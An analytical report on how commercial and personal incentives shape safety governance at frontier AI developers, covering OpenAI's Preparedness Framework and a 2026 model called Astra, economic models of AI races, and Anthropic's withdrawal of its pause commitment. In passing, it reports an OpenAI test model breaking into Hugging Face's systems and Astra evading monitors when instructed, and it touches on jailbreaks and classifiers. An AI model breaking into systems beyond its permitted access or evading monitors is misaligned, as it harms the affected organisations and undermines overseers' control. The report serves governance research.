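# How personal and corporate incentives hold back safety governance in AI development

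## How safety rules are adopted inside an AI company

Safety governance in AI development is the rules, bodies and outside checks that determine whether and how a company may train, use or release an AI model. It matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments have begun to regulate these companies, but the companies still write most of the detailed rules themselves, run most of the tests and judge the results. The people who make those judgments also have products to launch and investors to satisfy, and many hold shares in the company. People disagree about how far these incentives hold back safety measures, including measures the decision-makers sincerely favour.

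A developer sets out its main rules in a safety framework, a published policy that links what its models can do to the protections it will apply. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy and described its core as an "if-then" relationship: if measured risk reaches a set level, measured protection must reach a matching level, and the company should pause if it cannot meet that level. A capability threshold is the level of model ability that calls for the stronger protection. The protections, also called safeguards, range from training a model to refuse dangerous requests to encrypting it against theft.

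### From test to release

At many AI developers, outsiders cannot tell who makes the final decision on a release. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks they read do not make clear who holds final decision and veto rights. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found no clear answer in Anthropic's share prospectus either. OpenAI is more explicit, so its procedure is easier to trace.

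The second and current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of risk of severe harm and needs safeguards during development.

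A safety measure can stall at any stage of adoption. A governance bottleneck is a stage where a measure stalls because it burdens the people who could approve it, or because nobody has the job of approving it.

OpenAI first decides whether the framework covers a model. The framework applies to any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI's own leaders from several departments, decides doubtful cases. If staff underestimate a model, they can wrongly leave it out. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub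 Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. His account attributes the failure to poor forecasting, not to anyone's motives. However, monitoring costs money, and no manager has to approve that expense for a model that nobody considers dangerous.

Staff then run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to measure what a determined attacker could get out of it. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. This work needs people with the time and standing to do it, and it can be held up when nobody is in charge. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had no dedicated permanent head of preparedness. OpenAI had reassigned one head in mid-2024. Two executives then took over the work, but one left the company and the other moved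 to lead recruiting. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, as Constantin noted in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

The SAG then compares the results with the threshold. It can conclude that the model has crossed it, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve expert attackers, laboratory studies or outside assessors. OpenAI calls the determination a holistic judgment, so people can disagree about a borderline score, and there may not be time for a deep dive before the scheduled launch. But OpenAI also reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and European law, that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out.

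If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how harm could occur, the protections against each route to harm, and the risk that remains. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose others. It has to judge whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase OpenAI does not quantify. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review by AI Lab Watch, argues that the framework barely specifies how much assurance safeguards must give and so commits the company to little. This vagueness is common across the industry. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies they assessed below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they will accept. A loose standard makes it harder to see when incentives are holding back safety governance, since a group that gives way to a launch date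 can still report that the standard was met.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The chief executive or designee also appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and provides the resources for safeguards. OpenAI adds that leadership can decide without the SAG, which has no power to "filibuster". One person therefore has authority over a safeguard, its budget and the product it delays. This is the clearest place where safeguards could stall because the person who approves them also bears their cost. One argument for the arrangement is that somebody has to weigh a safeguard against everything else the company does, and a single named decision-maker is easier to hold accountable than a committee. Many high-risk industries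 also have an executive who works only on risk. Among the twelve AI companies, the median score for having one was zero, though Anthropic scored 75 per cent.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse the chief executive's decision if its members learn of the problem in time. Changes to the framework follow the same process, in which the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes a recommendation and the chief executive decides, so the person the rules constrain can also approve changes to them.

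### The case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra strained the procedure in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not meet new security controls and monitored all remaining internal work in which the model acted as an agent.

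The framework had few provisions for this situation. For a Critical model, the 2025 text calls for halting development until OpenAI has specified the safeguards for that level. OpenAI had expected to revise the text before any model reached it. On 18 August, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It had also paused one kind of training for about two weeks, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold.

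That run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The document left out what the SAG had recommended and who had accepted the remaining risk. OpenAI released the model two days later.

The new monitoring of training and use takes roughly 20 per cent extra computing power, Constantin reported, an unusually concrete figure for a safeguard. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning on all its models at or above a set level of ability. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI thus committed substantial computing power to monitoring and still released a model with a known weakness in one of its protections. Outsiders cannot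 easily judge whether the balance was right, because the framework sets no figure for acceptable risk.

### Who pays for caution

A company and the public can agree on every fact and still disagree about delaying a launch, because the company bears only part of the damage an accident would do. Suppose a company can add a safeguard by delaying a launch for a month, at a cost of $50 million. The safeguard cuts the chance of a serious accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The accident would do $20 billion of damage, so the delay prevents an expected loss of $200 million, four times its cost. But the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would bear the rest. The delay would save the company only $20 million in expected losses, so it launches on time.

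The $180 million that the company leaves out of its sum is an externality: a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Write C for the cost of delay, H for the damage, Δp for the cut in its probability and s for the share of the damage that the company bears. A company that counts only its own money delays when

s × Δp × H > C,

while the delay pays for society as a whole, if nobody else loses by it, when

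Δp × H > C.

In the example, the company would change its mind once s, the share of the loss it bears, passed 25 per cent. Legal liability and a reputation worth protecting both raise s. A rival with a similar product raises C, the cost of delay to the company, because customers who leave during the delay may not come back. For the largest disasters s tends to fall, since a company cannot pay out more than it owns. A company worth $100 billion could bear at most a fifth of a $500 billion loss, which is the scale of harm that OpenAI's framework addresses. Delay also harms users when a useful product arrives late, and if they lose enough, the delay is a mistake for everyone.

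This example simplifies the company to a single decision-maker. Incentives affect a release decision at the level of the market, the company and the individual, and a remedy at one level may have no effect at another.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows the influence of the market, which consists of rivals, customers and investors. It allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the rival. This is partly reasonable, because withholding an ability that anyone can get elsewhere protects few people. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk against competitors in this way, and warn that this could lower standards across companies. Customers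 want dependable products, which favors stricter rules, but they also dislike interruptions like those OpenAI predicted for Astra, whose safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work.

Inside an AI company, the pressures on safety governance come from budgets, rank and launch dates. Using a fifth more computing power for monitoring leaves less for other teams that want it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has committed to keeping its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", a reasonable aim from which its members can also infer what kind of advice will be welcome. These pressures would exist even without competitors, because a monopolist's departments would still compete for the same machines.

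An employee's main personal incentives are pay, promotion, belonging and belief in the mission. OpenAI advertised its head of preparedness post at $550,000 a year plus equity, according to SiliconANGLE. Such pay can attract a strong candidate, but the equity ties part of that person's wealth to a company whose launches they may have to slow. The effect of belief in the mission is harder to predict. An employee who thinks rivals are more reckless may cite safety as a reason to oppose a delay, while a colleague with the same belief may insist on the delay because the company ought to set an example.

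### Two starting points

Observers who agree on all of this still begin from opposite assumptions about AI companies.

Some argue that AI companies should be analysed as ordinary profit-seeking firms. Training a frontier model requires money that only large technology companies and investors can supply, and they expect a return. A developer that repeatedly held back for safety would lose funding, computing hardware and staff to one that did not, so the companies that remain at the frontier are those that behave commercially, whatever their founders intended. On this view, a voluntary safety framework lasts only as long as management finds it convenient. This can happen without anyone being cynical, because the result is the same if employees stop proposing safety measures they expect to be rejected.

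Others give more weight to the values of founders and employees, many of whom entered the field because they feared what AI might do. Skilled staff are scarce and can leave, so companies have some commercial reason to heed their convictions. Safety also often helps sell products. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to lose data or make unauthorised transactions, which both safety researchers and customers would consider an improvement. Such a company might accept costs that an ordinary firm would refuse, or might find that caution costs less than outsiders suppose.

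The Astra case fits either account. OpenAI gave up training time and computing power, as a company with safety-minded staff would. But it did so just after an embarrassing breach, when looking careful had commercial value, and the model was on sale within four weeks of the first warning. Axios reports that OpenAI insists the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, but outsiders cannot check this.

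Cases in which safety and profit clearly conflict would provide stronger evidence. If a company adopts an expensive safety measure with no recent scandal, no expected law and no customer asking for it, the decision is hard to explain as profit-seeking. It is also hard to explain why a profit-seeking company would keep a measure after its rivals have dropped theirs, or permanently give outsiders the power to block releases. Measures that companies adopt after bad publicity and drop when they begin to delay products would support the profit-seeking explanation.

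Comparing companies also helps show whether profit or values decide which safety rules they adopt. If profit does, firms under the same commercial pressure should become more alike, whereas they should stay different if values do. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18. But the scores measure written commitments, which may not match what companies do, and some of the commitments had weakened from one version to the next without a clear justification. Conduct is harder to compare because a company may never announce that it held back a launch, and an employee who decides against proposing a safeguard leaves no record of that decision.

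## What models of an AI race say about safety spending

Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of how much safety a purely self-interested developer would choose in a race against rivals. The company in the example above skimped because other people would bear most of the damage. In a race, a company may also skimp on precautions that protect itself, because a rival that skips them may finish first. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that industry insiders said the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

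An AI race is a collective action problem because all developers would gain if they all showed restraint, but each loses by showing it alone. In 2026, Anthropic relied on a version of this argument when it withdrew its promise to pause. The models help show when the argument holds, because changing one assumption can turn a reckless race into a safe one.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. The losers' safety levels do not affect this probability.

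A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For companies, e is probably best understood as how much a firm loses by coming second, which can be a lot even when the rivals have no ill will toward each other.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by d. Once the leader has chosen its safety level s, the trailing team can let it win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the trailing team. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, enough to make up for its lower capability. Winning that way is worth almost s − d. So the trailing team leaves the leader alone only if

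s(1 − e) ≥ s − d,

which simplifies to

s ≤ d / e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses d/e, or 1 where d/e is larger than that. This matches the result in the paper. For a lead of 0.2 it gives:

| Enmity e | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Safety at which the rival could overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | just under 0 (impossible) |
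| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | just under 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | just under 0.8 |

The trailing team never wins, but its ability to cut corners limits how careful the leader can be. At the highest enmity, the leader can give up its whole lead for safety, but no more. At an enmity of 0.2, the same lead is enough for complete safety, because the trailing team would rather see a careful rival succeed than take the extra risk itself.

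Armstrong and colleagues then let n teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill counts for more than corner-cutting. Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε in the one case in n in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

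s = μ / (e × n),

again with a ceiling of 1. Below the ceiling, doubling the number of teams halves the safety of each.

The paper has corresponding formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
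| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous in every row. Surprisingly, so does more knowledge of the teams' capabilities. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, and a weak team rarely wins. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close, which happens more often than a weak team winning.

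Both patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams slightly lowers the risk, because the winner is less likely to be weak. When enmity is low and skill matters little, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a related race between states and finds it usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. Except in such decisive races, the model finds public information safer than private information. It would therefore be rash to conclude from the 2013 paper that AI companies should keep their progress secret.

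### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

Armstrong's teams cannot change their capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Safety lowers the probability of "doom", a catastrophe that harms every firm, but delays the arrival of AGI. The firms believe that being first is enormously valuable.

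The model's main result is that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads each firm to devote a larger share of its resources to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom.

The second result is that when the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. An example with invented numbers shows how that can be rational. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 50 to the winner, doom is a loss of 100 for every firm, and the chance of doom is 60 per cent. Winning is then worth 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 100 = −40. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, which would leave each at 0. But a firm that drops out while a rival carries on expects −60, because it still faces the same chance of doom and can no longer win the prize, so it stays in the race. In UChicago Harris (2026), an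 account of the research published by the university of two of its authors, Dziuda uses this reasoning to explain why firms would keep racing, and the account applies it to executives who warn about advanced AI while investing billions in it.

The critical number also determines whether giving firms more resources reduces risk. More money or computing power per firm always speeds up AGI. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, probably because each has a prize worth protecting, but in a crowded market it makes doom more likely. A limit on computing power could thus reduce risk in a crowded industry and increase it in a concentrated one.

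Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several policies can help in some circumstances. Mergers reduce the number of firms in the race, and Dziuda suggests combining a limit on competitors with support for those that remain. A cautious public project could provide a safer route to AGI and lead private firms to take more care. A firm may also gain by committing itself to slower, safer development, since its rivals should respond by slowing down. Industry-wide rules can benefit firms in the same way, so a company that asks for regulation may simply want less pressure from its competitors.

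### Do more rivals always make things worse?

Mattias Polborn, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, had earlier reached a different result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. The effect of a new entrant therefore depends on how a model represents danger, and nobody yet knows which representation fits AI. This makes the case for mergers weaker than the 2026 paper alone would suggest.

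Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons for racing. Companies compete for a commercial prize, and each of N companies counts only one Nth of the danger that its own speed creates. A company accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the accumulated hazard of catastrophe by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving early improves a company's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. A common rule for all companies would require a reduction of only r. In Gan's main scenario, with three companies, the required reduction is 8.3 per cent a month for a racing company and 0.25 per cent under the common rule. The race lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Under the common rule, it lasts 69 months and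 the chance falls to 6 per cent.

Competition for the prize accounts for most of the risk in this scenario. Without it, the chance of catastrophe falls to 12 per cent, even though each company still ignores most of the danger it creates. If each company instead took all of that danger into account but still competed for the prize, the chance would be 33 per cent. However, Gan took the 75 per cent figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The numbers therefore illustrate a mechanism but are poor evidence of how real companies behave.

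Gan also tested a rule that made every company raise safety from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to about 54 per cent. It would have fallen further, but the companies also raised capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, which left no computing power for serving customers. No real company could afford that, and it happened because the model leaves out revenue from current services. The offset would probably be smaller in reality, but a rule that covers only safety spending still leaves companies free to speed up capability research.

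Gan is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about one company slowing down alone. In a race among three companies, when one slows down a little, its rivals do the same only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

### Where the assumptions may fail

In both main models, safety work slows a team down. In practice, some of it also helps sell the product, as with the lower risk of data loss that OpenAI reported for Astra. Suppose that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by only k units, because customer demand makes up for the rest. The score in Armstrong's model becomes c − k × s, and the leader's safety limit becomes d / (k × e). With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, lowering k from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4. If customer demand makes up for the whole loss,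 k is 0 and safety no longer conflicts with winning the race.

This commercial argument works best for faults that buyers notice and suffer from. A buyer has little reason to pay extra for an AI system that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon, and cannot easily check that it would refuse. A company could therefore spend heavily on reliability, describe all of it as safety, and still neglect the disasters that the race models are about.

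A company can also do more safety research without slowing its capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a company that moves computing power from serving customers to safety research. In the main scenario, doing this early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying any new capability. This result is within one percentage point of that from the best rule Gan tested that also slows research. The company keeps its place in the race but gives up some service to customers, so financial incentives could still discourage the measure.

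Legal liability changes the sums in another way. In Armstrong's model a disaster is equally bad for everyone, whoever causes it. Now add a penalty L, measured against the value of winning, for the team that causes the disaster. Overtaking is then worth (s − d) − L × (1 − s + d) to the trailing team, and the leader's safety can rise to

(d + L + d × L) / (e + L).

With d = 0.2, e = 1 and a penalty equal to the prize, safety rises from 0.2 to 0.7. This effect depends on the penalty falling on whoever caused the harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which a catastrophe harms every player equally, whoever caused it, so the prospect of a larger one does not change when any of them deploys. Liability would impose an additional loss on the company responsible, but only up to the amount it can pay.

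Leads may also be larger, or less decisive, than the models suppose. In the two-team case, a leader whose advantage is at least as large as e can afford complete safety. Armstrong's model also gives the whole race to whoever is slightly ahead, which makes a small cut in safety very tempting. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, an essay on an online forum, relaxes assumptions of this kind. Between equally careful rivals, a small cut in safety then pays only if

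(relative gain in the chance of winning) × e > relative loss of safety.

Suppose two companies each have a safety level of 0.9 and an even chance of winning. One of them can raise its chance to 60 per cent by cutting its safety to 0.81. At e = 1, the cut raises its expected payoff from 0.45 to about 0.49. At e = 0.2, the cut lowers the payoff from 0.81 to about 0.77, so the company keeps its precautions. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that firms may rush to deploy when being first is profitable, but may also hold back because arriving second can let them learn from a rival's experience.

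### Whether rivals can cooperate

In both main models each company chooses for itself. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies can sometimes cooperate instead. Cooperation is more likely when companies trust each other, gain a lot if all cooperate and lose a lot if none does. It is also more likely when a company loses little if a rival breaks the agreement and gains little by breaking it first. Several of these conditions correspond to a lower e in Armstrong's model. One way to lower e is a windfall clause, a promise to share extreme profits from AI, because a company that will receive part of its rival's winnings loses less if the rival wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines this idea with a version of Armstrong's model.

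The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that companies would settle for very low safety. In *AI races*, an unpublished note, he argues that every party could do better by other means, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out or agreeing to publish safety research. This shows that better bargains exist, but not that rivals will reach them or keep them.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a collective action problem, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, so promises are worthless without enforcement. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that AI development works this way. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that whether a firm would stop if its rival did depends on the level of risk. When risk is low compared with the profit from going further, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When risk is high, it prefers to stop if its rival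 stops, but neither wants to stop first. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. Their statements fit the high-risk case, although they gave up nothing by making them.

In the high-risk case, the race ends at a limited level of technology if each firm sees at once that the other has stopped. If firms learn this very slowly, both can keep racing until disaster, because a firm that stops gives up its position long before its rival responds. The same can happen if each firm thinks the other will probably never stop. Armstrong's warning about information concerned a rival's capability, but the useful information here is whether a rival has stopped. An outside inspector could in principle confirm that a company has stopped without revealing how advanced its models are.

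Gan calculates that if every company published its findings at once, the industry would slow to the pace of the common rule, because no company could get ahead. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, safety falls to zero when teams are equally capable (d = 0) and there is any enmity between them. The results differ because Armstrong's teams can still pull ahead by cutting precautions, while Gan's companies all advance together. Real companies could withhold some findings, so openness might leave them close in capability and still racing.

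Antitrust law also restricts agreements between competitors. AI companies have asked for an exemption for safety talks, a request that *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls a ruse.

### What company behaviour would show

If Armstrong's model describes the industry, a leading company should take more precautions as its lead grows and fewer as a rival catches up. A shorter testing period soon after a competitor's strong release would support the model, especially if the company had no technical reason to test less. A leader that kept its tests and safeguards unchanged while its lead disappeared would be evidence against the model, unless those safeguards also helped sell the product. OpenAI's option to relax its requirements after a rival's release fits the model, but this is only weak evidence until OpenAI uses the option.

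If the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is right, existing companies will move a larger share of their computing power and staff from safety to speed when a well-funded competitor enters, and a merger will have the reverse effect. Total safety spending is a poor test of this, because it can rise in a growing industry while safety's share of resources falls. If that share stayed the same through several entries and exits, the model's central result would be in doubt. If it rose as more companies entered, Polborn's earlier model would look more plausible.

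Their claim about commitment is easier to test. If it is right, rivals should slow down after one company commits to a slower course in a way it cannot quietly undo. If they keep the same pace or speed up, Gan's account of restraint fits better. A promise the company can withdraw at will does not test either account, because rivals have no reason to believe it.

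## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal in 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop developing more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, mainly arguing that its rivals might not stop too. The promise never required Anthropic to pause, so nobody knows whether it would have done so. But the employee who led the policy's rewriting published a detailed account of how the promise had affected decisions inside the company. Few other safety rules in the industry have a comparable insider account.

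### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) matched each capability threshold to a set of safeguards, which the company called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because they concerned models several generations away. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not implement the safeguards before reaching the next level.

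When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, it said it had hoped the original would make staff work faster on safeguards, because a launch would depend on them. It had also hoped that other companies would copy the policy, in what it calls a "race to the top", and that a model reaching a threshold would provide evidence to persuade governments to act. Anthropic recognised that one company might never manage the highest levels alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by then.

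The promise had an escape clause in a footnote. Williams and Freund quote the 2023 wording, which applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. Anthropic widened the clause in version 2, in October 2024. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, though it would also press the US government to regulate. The clause no longer required an imminent catastrophe, only a competitor less careful than Anthropic, which is common in a competitive industry. The promise to pause now depended on how Anthropic's rivals behaved, although few people outside the company seem to have read it that way.

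Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy too. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than well. In March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to have tests for each safety level ready by the time it built models at the level below. It published a reason for each change and also added thresholds, including one for models that speed up AI research.

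### Where the policy worked

In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It could no longer make a good case that its models would give little help to people of modest skill who wanted chemical or biological weapons, though it had no strong evidence that the models would give them much help. The safeguards made the product more expensive to run and sometimes blocked legitimate customers.

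On 14 May, shortly before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders or by insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting round a model's restrictions, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly changed the risk. The argument is reasonable, but the timing supports a suspicion that the company fits its requirements to what it can already meet.

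Much of what outsiders know about the policy in practice comes from Holden Karnofsky. In 2023 he worked on the idea of such policies with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the writing of version 3, and published his own account of it the day it was released. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and has disclosed that the marriage gives him a financial interest in the company. His account is therefore most credible where it is awkward for Anthropic, and less so where he concludes that the commercially convenient choice was also the right one.

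Karnofsky's main example of success is resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Anthropic's researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content, largely because the RSP pressured them to. Engineers also had to keep the classifiers cheap to run and build them into the systems that serve customers. Other staff had to answer complaints about harmless requests that the classifiers blocked and decide which customers could have an exemption. Partners who sell access to Anthropic's models had to run the same checks.

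These people worked in different departments, under different managers, and had other priorities. Karnofsky thinks that without the policy, only some of them would have cared about jailbreaks, and the protection would have been weak because so many things had to go right. The RSP made the goal official. A senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, met regularly with the departments and took part in decisions that might weaken the protection. This removed one kind of governance bottleneck, in which nobody has the job of seeing a measure through. Anthropic also published a report on its safeguards, so staff who wanted to relax a protection had to consider how they would explain the change in the next edition.

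Karnofsky is less sure that the results justified the effort. He says the same of security, where the RSP drew attention to preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He thinks one measure, a limit on how much data could leave Anthropic's systems, was a fairly good bet, but he worries that the company neglected duller work that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

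### "The wrong incentives"

Anthropic's work on the next level went badly. The company had never spelled out ASL-4 and ASL-5, but staff generally understood that these levels would require protecting model weights from state-backed thieves, and perhaps also preventing such attackers from jailbreaking the models. The requirements would apply once a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction, or could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of such models within two years.

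Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protections in that time unless Anthropic paused, possibly for years, or prioritised security so heavily that the effect was similar. Anthropic's announcement cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

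The ASL-4 requirement gave staff little to work towards because nobody believed they could meet it. The ASL-3 targets had been demanding but achievable, and people had hurried to reach them. For ASL-4, Karnofsky writes, the company could either try long shots that would probably waste a great deal of effort, or improve gradually and hope the requirement would not apply soon. Gradual improvement may well have been sensible, but the company could have pursued it without promising to pause.

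The promise also affected how Anthropic assessed its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require it to slow down or stop. That would hurt the company badly and, in Karnofsky's view, bring little visible benefit to the public. He reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. His report of the pressure is still the most valuable evidence in his account, because a company has no obvious reason to want it known.

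Such pressure can work without anyone lying, because the tests leave room for judgment. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models had appeared by the time it finished. Suppose honest experts could put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold anywhere between 30 and 70 per cent. If crossing it means stopping work for a year, a team can conclude that the model has not crossed it by settling each doubtful point in the company's favour.

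A company can relieve this pressure either by reducing what it stands to lose from an unwelcome finding or by giving the decision to someone who has nothing to lose from it. In version 3, Anthropic mostly chose the first.

### What version 3 changed

Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026 and a lightly revised version 3.1 on 2 April. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

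| Subject | Before version 3 | Since version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell short, subject to the escape clause | Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a clear lead or its rivals have strong safeguards |
| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse | Anthropic had to have them | Anthropic will keep them or improve on them, whatever rivals do |
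| Security against state-backed theft | Anthropic would need it at a higher safety level | Anthropic recommends it to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Anthropic had to argue that the risk was acceptable once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Anthropic sets itself goals for a much higher threshold and recommends that all developers make a strong safety argument there |
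| Public reporting | Anthropic reported on capabilities and on safeguards | Anthropic reports on overall risk every three to six months |

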